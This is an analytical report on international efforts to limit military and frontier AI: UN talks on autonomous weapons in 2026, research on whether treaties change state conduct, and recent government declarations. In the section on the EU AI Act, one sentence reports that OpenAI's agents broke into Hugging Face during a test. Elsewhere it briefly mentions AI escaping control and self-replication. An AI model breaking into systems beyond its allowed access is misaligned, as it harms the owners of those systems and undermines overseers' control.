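UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, though they did not establish that a drone had chosen a target by itself. The war in Ukraine then gave armies a strong reason to want more autonomy, because both sides jam radio signals and a drone that can finish its attack alone is more useful than one that needs a pilot throughout. By August 2026, reports had linked autonomous weapons to civilian deaths in Ukraine. Activists say autonomous drones have struck targets in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on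 AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Armies now use AI to propose targets much faster. The US military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of its war with Iran, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), summarising reporting by The Washington Post. A system like this is not an autonomous weapon if people decide on each strike. But at about one target every minute and a half, careful human review would take a large staff.

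### From September to November 2026

The expert group held its final session in early September 2026. The US and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). InternetUA reports that the two delegations also removed requirements for the weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably", and for their users to take account of ethics, over about 15 hours behind closed doors. Each had brought around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

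These deletions are hard to reconcile with the argument that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than people. If the US and Russia expected their weapons to be accurate, they should have had little reason to object to a reliability requirement. They may have objected more to giving other states a way to judge them than to the standard itself.

Even so, every party accepted the remaining text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the text did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

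On 23 September, ministers and UN officials met in New York to build support for a treaty. Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines sponsored the meeting with the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and two campaign groups, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). None of the sponsoring governments leads in military AI. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, acknowledged that rules would have to assure states that restraint "will not undermine their legitimate security interests".

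Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule ending in 2028.

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide. Russia delayed the opening with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the expert group's proposed task then shrank.

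| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Schialer's October draft | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", partly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

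Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The talks ended just before 5:00 on 21 November, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Guardian.

The experts now have two years to draw up rules, but the parties have not decided whether they will be binding. Before the conference, the US and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines, according to Løvold, so they accepted a deadline but no commitment to binding rules.

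### Slow success or warning

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might see the glass as half empty. The mandate did advance, since in 2023 the parties had asked the expert group only for "elements" of an instrument and they have now asked for the instrument itself. The US and Russia could have refused but accepted this. The ban on blinding lasers, also a CCW protocol, took nine years from the first proposal, so 13 years of talks without a treaty is slow but not hopeless. Opponents could also change their minds if cheap autonomous drones reached terrorists, a fear expressed in the 2015 letter.

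The case for reading the campaign as a warning rests more on how the two sides' interests have changed than on the number of years it has lasted. Autonomous weapons were only a prospect in 2014, but they are now useful to armies at war, and two more years of drafting will not make them less attractive. The US has gone from voting for a mild resolution to voting against a stronger one. Under the new mandate, any party can block the text or, if it is agreed, prevent it from becoming binding.

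The pessimists have the better case on binding limits. The CCW may well produce some document by 2028, but the US and Russia seem unlikely to both accept a prohibition unless one of them changes its policy. The optimists' case is stronger on norms, since all the parties have agreed that humans remain responsible for using these weapons, although two of them still deleted human review of targets.

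### Going round the veto

Campaigners against landmines faced the same obstacle in the 1990s, and Canada avoided it by inviting willing states to negotiate elsewhere. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3.

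Løvold concludes that states serious about limiting AI weapons must now look outside the CCW. They appear to have enough support, since he counts 130 countries in favour of a treaty. They may also have a sponsor, because Austria's foreign minister told the New York forum that her country was ready to work with any state willing to negotiate.

Such a treaty could probably have clear prohibitions within a couple of years, but the US, Russia and Israel would be unlikely to join. Its supporters would have to hope that it made the weapons disreputable even in countries that had not joined. That would be harder than with mines, because a mine is a distinct object that people can photograph and count, whereas a drone that needs a pilot today may attack by itself after a software update. Observers would often struggle to tell whether a pilot had controlled the drone used in a strike.

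### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

Many countries, and even small workshops, can build autonomous drones. But frontier AI needs huge data centres and advanced chips, and it comes from a few companies, most of them in the US and China. The US and Chinese governments could limit most frontier development by regulating their own companies, without 128 states agreeing. The failure in Geneva is therefore weak evidence about whether a few powers could reach an agreement.

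But the same concentration makes it much harder to work around a refusal by either of them. The approach used for landmines would help more with limits on uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, that many governments can adopt or give up on their own.

The incentives also differ, because an army can benefit from autonomous weapons even when its enemies have them, while an AI system that escapes control may harm the country that built it. The Geneva talks are therefore a closer parallel to a limit on recursive self-improvement than to a ban on uncontrolled self-replication.

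Campaigners followed the usual advice and sought a ban before autonomous weapons were common, but the talks took so long that armies found uses for the weapons first. Frontier AI is developing faster than drones did, and a two-year drafting period would span several generations of models. Negotiators who wanted to limit it would need a forum where no single state could stall the talks.

Still, this is only one campaign, and it faced an unusual obstacle because one of its two main opponents was fighting a war with drones during the last several years of the talks. It also offers no evidence on whether states would comply with an AI limit, since they have not yet agreed on a rule.

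## Statistics on whether treaties and pledges change conduct

Countries have concluded more than 250,000 international treaties. Researchers have measured the effects of only a tiny fraction of them, and the results are mostly discouraging. The main difficulty in measuring a treaty's effect is working out what governments would have done without it.

### Fifty-three treaties

Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, led a ten-year project to pool the statistical evidence. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National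 Academy of Sciences* in 2022.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, covers treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. It found that only those on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In the other five areas, it found no measurable effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

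Trade treaties have an advantage because they exchange benefits. A country that raises a forbidden tariff hurts a partner, which then has a reason to bring a case against it. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that a government that mistreats its own citizens does other governments no comparable harm. A limit on frontier AI would resemble a trade treaty in this respect, since each power would care a great deal whether its rival cheated.

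Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. This fits the game theory, in which detection doesn't deter violations unless there is a penalty. But oversight often relies on governments to report on themselves. In global health, critics regularly question such reports because governments can manipulate them, according to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*. The finding is therefore weak evidence about inspectors who can enter a chemical plant or a data centre.

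Smaller groups of countries also did better, particularly those with fewer than about five members. That is mildly encouraging for an agreement among the few states that host frontier developers. However, Poirier thinks small groups may succeed because their members are already like-minded, which the US and China are not.

The effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date of signature and smaller when they measured from ratification. They found no effect when measuring from entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier infer that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the legal duty does. If so, even a political declaration on AI red lines might have some influence on them. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties just after changing their conduct for other reasons.

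There are several reasons to treat the headline result with caution. The 53 treaties are those researchers chose to study and could measure, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties are "insufficiently studied". To combine studies that measured different things, the team converted their results to z-statistics. A z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, so a small effect measured precisely can score higher than a large one measured roughly. The result on children's rights is especially hard to interpret because every UN member except the US has joined that convention, leaving almost no outsiders for comparison. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* is also more hopeful about soft international law, and cites research that found various mechanisms have secured compliance with it.

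### High compliance, no effect

States that sign a treaty differ from those that don't, and this selection effect can make a treaty appear to change conduct when it hasn't. Suppose 60 of 100 states sign a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Of the 60 that sign, 57 (95%) keep the ban, while only 10 of the other 40 (25%) refrain from building such systems. If those 57 states never meant to build them, the treaty has changed nothing, despite the higher compliance among its members.

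A more demanding treaty could have a worse compliance record and achieve more.

| | Easy treaty | Demanding treaty |
|---|---|---|
| States that sign | 60 | 60 |
| Signatories that would have complied anyway | 57 | 30 |
| Signatories that comply | 57 | 45 |
| Compliance rate | 95% | 75% |
| States that changed their conduct | 0 | 15 |

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, responded to scholars who had found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement. Those scholars blamed most violations on vague wording, limited resources or events beyond a government's control, and thought punishment did more harm than good. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but thought it showed little about the need for enforcement. They compared it to judging school orchestras by their mistakes, since an orchestra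 that has cut its rehearsals may still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music.

They argued that the important measure is the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting, so they need heavier penalties. In their model of two countries that each start with a 100% tariff, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

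They found few deep treaties that lacked strong enforcement. The SALT II arms agreement, for example, allowed American and Soviet nuclear arsenals to grow by 50–70%. They also doubted that the Montreal Protocol had much effect, because most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified it, and polluters had been willing to make them anyway. This makes the protocol a weaker precedent for AI limits. However, governments later tightened it into a complete phase-out, which a study of the first cuts cannot assess.

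### Measuring the effect of one promise

Political scientists have tried to separate a treaty's own effect from selection, the tendency of states to join treaties they would have followed anyway, by studying Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept it agree not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports. Between 1967 and 1997, signatories restricted these payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for other members. After adjusting for economic conditions and other measurable differences, Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

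According to *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005), governments had changed their conduct before they signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing, and the IMF usually encouraged states to sign only once they had removed most of their restrictions. Differences in conduct between signatories and other states could therefore reflect which states chose to sign, rather than any effect of signing.

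Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as economic growth, but a government's commitment to open markets is harder to observe. Von Stein used a selection model, which estimates two equations together:

tendency to sign = measured factors + u

tendency to restrict payments = measured factors + e

Here u and e stand for all unmeasured factors. If they are unrelated, an ordinary comparison is fair. If they are negatively correlated, governments that are keener to sign are less likely to restrict payments whether or not they sign, so an ordinary comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Von Stein found a correlation of −0.53 among signatories and concluded that the commitment itself had little power to constrain them.

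Replying in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) put von Stein's new estimate at 13 points and argued that the effect was still substantial. On similarly low estimates, a country that had restricted payments a year earlier had a 24% chance of doing so again if it had not signed and an 11% chance if it had. They also argued that a treaty can both attract states that are already willing to comply and constrain them. A government that sincerely intends to keep a promise may be tempted to break it in a crisis, and having signed gives it more to lose. It may also change its conduct early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for that change.

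Simmons and Hopkins traced most of the drop from 27 points to 13 to technical choices other than the correction for selection. When they removed that correction from von Stein's model, the estimate rose only from about 13 points to 16. They preferred matching, which pairs each country that signed with a similar one that did not. Of 66 signings, they could match between 42 and 47. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 points less likely to have restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43.

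Matching cannot correct for differences that nobody has measured, so von Stein's objection still partly holds. But the treaty probably had a real effect. Governments that signed were partly trying to reassure investors, who could take their money elsewhere if a government broke its promise. Investors might not punish a state that broke an AI limit, and might even reward it.

### Summit promises

Governments choose how binding an agreement is as well as whether to join it. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, suggest that leaders of democracies may anticipate political damage at home if they break a more binding environmental treaty. If this makes them avoid such treaties, a simple comparison of binding and non-binding agreements will be misleading about whether binding terms change conduct.

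The largest running record of non-binding promises comes from the University of Toronto, where researchers have published yearly reports on compliance with G7 promises since 1996 and later extended the method to the G20. They give each member +1 for full compliance with a promise, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. They then convert the average score S to a percentage:

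P = 50 × (S + 1)

A member that started work on every promise and finished none would therefore score 50%. The headline figures below come from the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) and the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025). The full-compliance row counts only the +1 scores in the reports' tables.

| | G7, 2025 summit | G20, 2024 summit |
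|---|---|---|
| Promises scored | 20 of 148 | 13 of 174 |
| Headline compliance | 80% | 70% |
| Full compliance | 66% | 50% |
| US headline score | 73% | 27% |

The G20 figure is typical, since *Improving G20 Compliance to Control Climate* (Kirton, Warren and Koch, 2017) also reported an average of 70%. The G7 figure is unusually low, as the previous four summits scored 90% to 96%.

The researchers' choice of promises may inflate governments' scores. For the G20, they select promises that members can keep at least partly within a year. Many are also vague. All G7 members fully complied with a promise to promote investment in quantum technology, which most of them would surely have done anyway. The lowest score, 31%, was for a more specific promise to produce a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum standards. But demanding promises do not always score lower. In *G7 France*,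 Kokotsis reports 86% compliance with ambitious, strongly worded energy promises and 81% with weaker ones.

Neither score shows what governments would have done without the summits. The G20 Research Group, which produces the G20 scores, judged that most of the 195 commitments from the 2025 Johannesburg summit were weak and largely promised to continue existing work. The G7 sample included two promises about AI, but both were to promote its use.

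The gap between the two American scores is more informative for AI limits. The Biden administration made the G20 promises two months before Donald Trump took office, while Trump was president when the G7 made its promises in 2025. The promises differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a new government may do much less to honor a declaration its predecessor made. The Biden-era commitment on AI and nuclear launch could weaken in the same way.

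Voluntary codes can have little effect even when nobody openly rejects them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined the effect in four high-income countries of a World Health Organization code on recruiting foreign health workers. Four years after the code's adoption, most interviewees said it had not significantly changed their country's policy or regulations. An earlier study had found much the same eleven months after adoption.

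### How often petitions succeed

British government websites recorded failed petitions as well as successful ones, so they are a better guide to the average petition than famous appeals are. In *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street*, Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013) studied 8,326 petitions from between 2009 and 2011. They defined success as reaching 500 signatures, the number that guaranteed an official response. Of these petitions, 6% succeeded, half of them within two days.

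The government then raised the requirement to 10,000 signatures for a response and 100,000 to qualify for a parliamentary debate. *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013) tracked 19,789 petitions on the new site. Half had a single signature, 0.7% reached 10,000 and 0.1% reached 100,000.

A response or a debate also falls far short of a change in policy. The most popular petition of the 2015–2017 parliament, with 4.15 million signatures, called for a second referendum on leaving the EU, according to *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019). The UK left without holding one. But Hale and colleagues report that officials privately admitted a petition against charging drivers by the mile had helped to get the plan scrapped. Neither study counts how many petitions changed policy, so the success rate by that standard is unknown,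 though it can hardly be above a few per cent.

These figures probably understate the prospects of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Anyone with an email address could start a British petition, whereas the Call began with Nobel laureates, former presidents and organisations that could lobby diplomats for months. But the Call needs rival governments to act together, while most British petitions asked one government to act within its own powers.

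### A starting estimate for AI

The summit scores suggest that a typical government has a 50–65% chance of fully carrying out a political declaration on AI within a year, often because it had planned to take those actions anyway. The 2022 analysis suggests a starting assumption that a binding limit without penalties will have no measurable effect. The IMF studies support a more hopeful estimate for a treaty that governments have reason to keep. In those studies, signing seems to have changed the conduct of between one in eight and one in four countries that had recently imposed restrictions.

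These averages may be too optimistic for frontier AI, where a single major power could cause a limit to fail. If the US and China each had an independent 66% chance of complying fully, the chance that both would do so is only about 44%. In practice their choices would be linked, which could help if each held back because the other did, or hurt if one violation led to another.

Few of the agreements in these statistics restrained a strategic technology during a race. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, was one that did. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever drawn up and the one with the most compliance problems. A country could conceal a warship's true weight even though the ship itself was hard to hide. Japan broke the rules systematically, and the US missed most of the violations and did little about the ones it knew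 of.

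## What governments have said and done since 2025

Governments' conduct since the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* came out in September 2025 is more direct evidence of what they will do about AI than past treaties are. The organisers wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026, and would have settled for a formal step towards one.

| Requested by the end of 2026 | In place in early December 2026 |
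|---|---|
| International agreement on red lines | None |
| Verification and enforcement | None internationally; the EU can fine companies under its own law |
| Independent body to oversee a treaty | None; a UN scientific panel gives advice |
| At least a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations | Only for autonomous weapons |
| Or a ministerial statement opening treaty negotiations | None |

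With less than four weeks of the year left, governments will almost certainly miss the ambitious target and probably the modest one too.

### Washington's refusal

The US has opposed international control of AI throughout this period. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, it declined to sign a mild statement on inclusive AI that about 60 countries, including China, endorsed. Two days after the Global Call was published, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the US and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has no power to regulate.

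In his "globalist scheme" speech of 22 September 2026, Trump explained why he rejected AI regulation. He said that whoever masters AI first wins, and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. He also compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change, which he wrongly called a false alarm.

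These reasons would need different answers. An agreement that limited China equally could, in principle, remove the fear of losing the race. It would do less for someone who thinks limits would stifle growth, and would seem pointless to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. In the worked game, Trump would be the unworried power, which races unless cheating carries a penalty. But Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also said "we have to be careful" and promised that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely.

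Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, that the US has no incentive to constrain AI companies through an international agreement because it hosts many of the largest ones and can regulate them at home if it chooses. This is convincing for harms that American companies cause, but less so for harms from Chinese models, which American law cannot prevent.

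### Talks with Beijing

Within four days of Trump's speech, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

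The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. China's State Council announced the same dialogue and channel but still called the technology "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy shows that two governments can give different accounts of an agreement when they publish separate statements.

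The first session of the dialogue took place during the eighth round of US-China economic talks that September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Tying the dialogue to trade talks gives officials a regular occasion to discuss AI, but a quarrel over tariffs could end the discussion. Biden's officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 for AI talks separate from trade, but did not hold a second round.

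Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but neither government published a text defining the guardrails.

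As one example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). In the same interview, he described the rule more narrowly, as a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a human. A general who approved an air campaign would satisfy the narrower version even if AI then chose every target. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

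The closest thing to a red line between the two countries is still the understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, which affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was narrower than what Bessent described, but the White House published it. It was a political declaration without verification or penalties, and it probably required neither government to change its plans.

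Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. So Washington is willing to impose strict cross-border limits on frontier AI when they fall on its rival. Beijing could reasonably suspect that American proposals for shared guardrails are also meant to constrain China.

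The restrictions could also become less useful in negotiations. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy and is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China catches up, the US will no longer be able to offer it chips in return for accepting a limit.

### What China proposes and what it signs

Chinese leaders speak much more favorably of international governance. In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose an international institution for AI, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Premier Li Qiang presented the proposal in Shanghai and stressed that developing countries should share in the technology. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

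China's record of signing is more mixed. It joined the declaration from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the Paris statement of 2025, both of which set out general principles. It attended the 2024 Seoul summit but did not join the 27 countries that promised to identify thresholds for severe risk. That September it declined to endorse a blueprint for responsible military AI that about 60 countries supported.

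China already regulates AI companies, requiring developers to register many public AI services and label AI-made content. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the obstacle is outside inspection, because China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential models and training processes. This transparency–security trade-off would affect a limit on self-improvement much more than a general promise of human control.

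China's support for global governance also serves its own interests. China has less compute than its rival, so it could benefit from any rule that slows the rival down, and it risks little by proposing an institution that the rival will refuse to join. An offer to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be much stronger evidence that China wanted a limit.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

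The boldest recent appeal from governments came from middle powers, states with diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI. On 21 September 2026, leaders of Finland, Norway and other countries issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and made three requests.

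| Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|
| Companies | "Develop" transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation |
| Governments and regional organisations | "Further develop and coordinate" common standards, "strengthen" transparency and "ensure" that all regions have access to expertise |
| UN member states | "Build on" existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds |

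The strongest word in the text is "mandatory", but it appears in the request to companies, and a company can drop a testing requirement it sets for itself. Only governments can make testing mandatory for every company, and the signers did not promise to do so.

The request to UN members is more ambitious in substance. An institution that could verify limits and summon governments when a model crossed a threshold would be much of what the Global Call proposes. But the request is only to "explore creating" it, and a state could do that by holding a few meetings and then deciding against it. Even if states did create it, under the text it would only "convene" them once a threshold was crossed. They would not have to stop anything, and the text lists no capability that AI must never have.

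The original list of signers has 22 names, including the president of the European Commission and both the president and prime minister of Finland, so it represents 20 countries and the Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Published counts are higher: Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission, and *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22 countries.

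The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were absent. None of the signers' countries hosts a company at the frontier of AI development. But the Netherlands has unusual influence because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already restricts exports of these machines to China, largely under American pressure. Using them as leverage over the US would be far more confrontational.

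Britain and France may still support international rules despite their absence. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make AI the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). President Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit AI models and that France intends to take part in the race to develop them, according to Xinhua. A government that hopes to catch up may support audits but dislike a limit that would keep it behind.

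Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted countries to act at once. He proposed that each country license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement and exclude from its market companies that fail basic safety requirements. Middle powers could exclude such companies without American or Chinese consent. Losing the German, Canadian and Australian markets together would be costly for a frontier developer, though it could still train any model at home.

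### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later France hosted the next attempt, the Paris Call. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the September call. The more important additions were ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Four civil society organisations also signed. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers did not sign.

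The signers are "committed to establishing" a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common technical standards would support the framework. The signers "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a shared repository, which could include stress tests and risk assessments. They also "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised.

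The last promise has the firmest wording, but its content depends on each country's authorities. Where a government has set no standards, a company can keep the promise without doing anything. The promise to publish evaluations is easier to check, since outsiders can see whether the results appear. However, the signers decide which findings are too sensitive to release.

The Paris Call goes further than the September text in one respect, because companies that build frontier models signed it alongside governments. They acknowledged loss of control as a risk that the common framework should address. But they did not agree on a level of risk at which they would have to stop, so the Paris Call lacks the kind of red line proposed in the Global Call.

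### The UN's moving deadline

According to Stanciuc, UN human rights chief Volker Türk told the Human Rights Council in September that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and urged the countries that develop AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines. It was sensible to address those countries, but Türk cannot make them negotiate. He also plans to deal directly with AI companies.

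On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports his suggestion that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

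This is later and weaker than what the Global Call requested. A risk-management framework sets out how developers should handle dangers, but it can leave them free to build anything they judge safe enough. Guterres was firmer about nuclear weapons, saying that humans alone must decide whether to use them. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for these proposals.

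The UN could in theory act faster, because the Security Council can impose duties on every member state. In 2004, for example, it required them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the US and China can each veto such a decision. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council on 23 September 2026 and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, but no binding rule followed.

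Many governments also want international talks to expand their access to AI. The Barbados summit's main document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have some computing power. A treaty might attract poorer states by offering such access, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power. The offer would do little to persuade the United States and China, which already have the most computing power.

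### The law that already binds

The EU has gone further than any of these declarations. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned several uses of AI, including:

- harmful manipulation, and exploiting people's age, disability or poverty;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime purely from profiling or personality;
- building facial-recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
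- reading emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but lets them use it to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects in serious crimes.

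The bans partly cover two of the Global Call's ten sample red lines, those on social scoring and manipulation. They do not cover self-replication, self-improvement or systems that nobody can shut down. Developers of the largest general-purpose models, including those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, must instead assess and reduce serious risks. That compute threshold does not limit how capable a model may be.

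The Act has large exemptions. It does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Many of the dangers that worry the Global Call's signers could arise at that stage. For example, OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and companies can use AI to improve AI without selling the result.

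The Council of Europe's convention covers more countries but requires less. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It excludes national defence and mostly exempts research. Governments may apply its obligations directly to companies or achieve the same aims by other measures.

One clause in the convention comes close to a red line. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the clause does not require a party to ban anything.

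The two texts show that governments sometimes accept binding rules on AI. But European governments wrote them mainly to protect citizens from harmful uses, which they could do without giving up a strategic advantage, and they exempted the military. The texts are therefore poor evidence that the US or China would accept a limit on the capabilities they are racing to develop.

### Would a crisis change this?

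Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. They think better summits cannot overcome the deadlock between the US and China, but a crisis might, because it leaves less time to decide and weakens those who would block an agreement. Their examples include a financial crash caused by AI, misuse of autonomous weapons and loss of control over an AI system.

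After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments took only until September to adopt one convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents and another on helping after them. The first took effect in October. But a treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves took until 1994, and it left much of the detail to each country.

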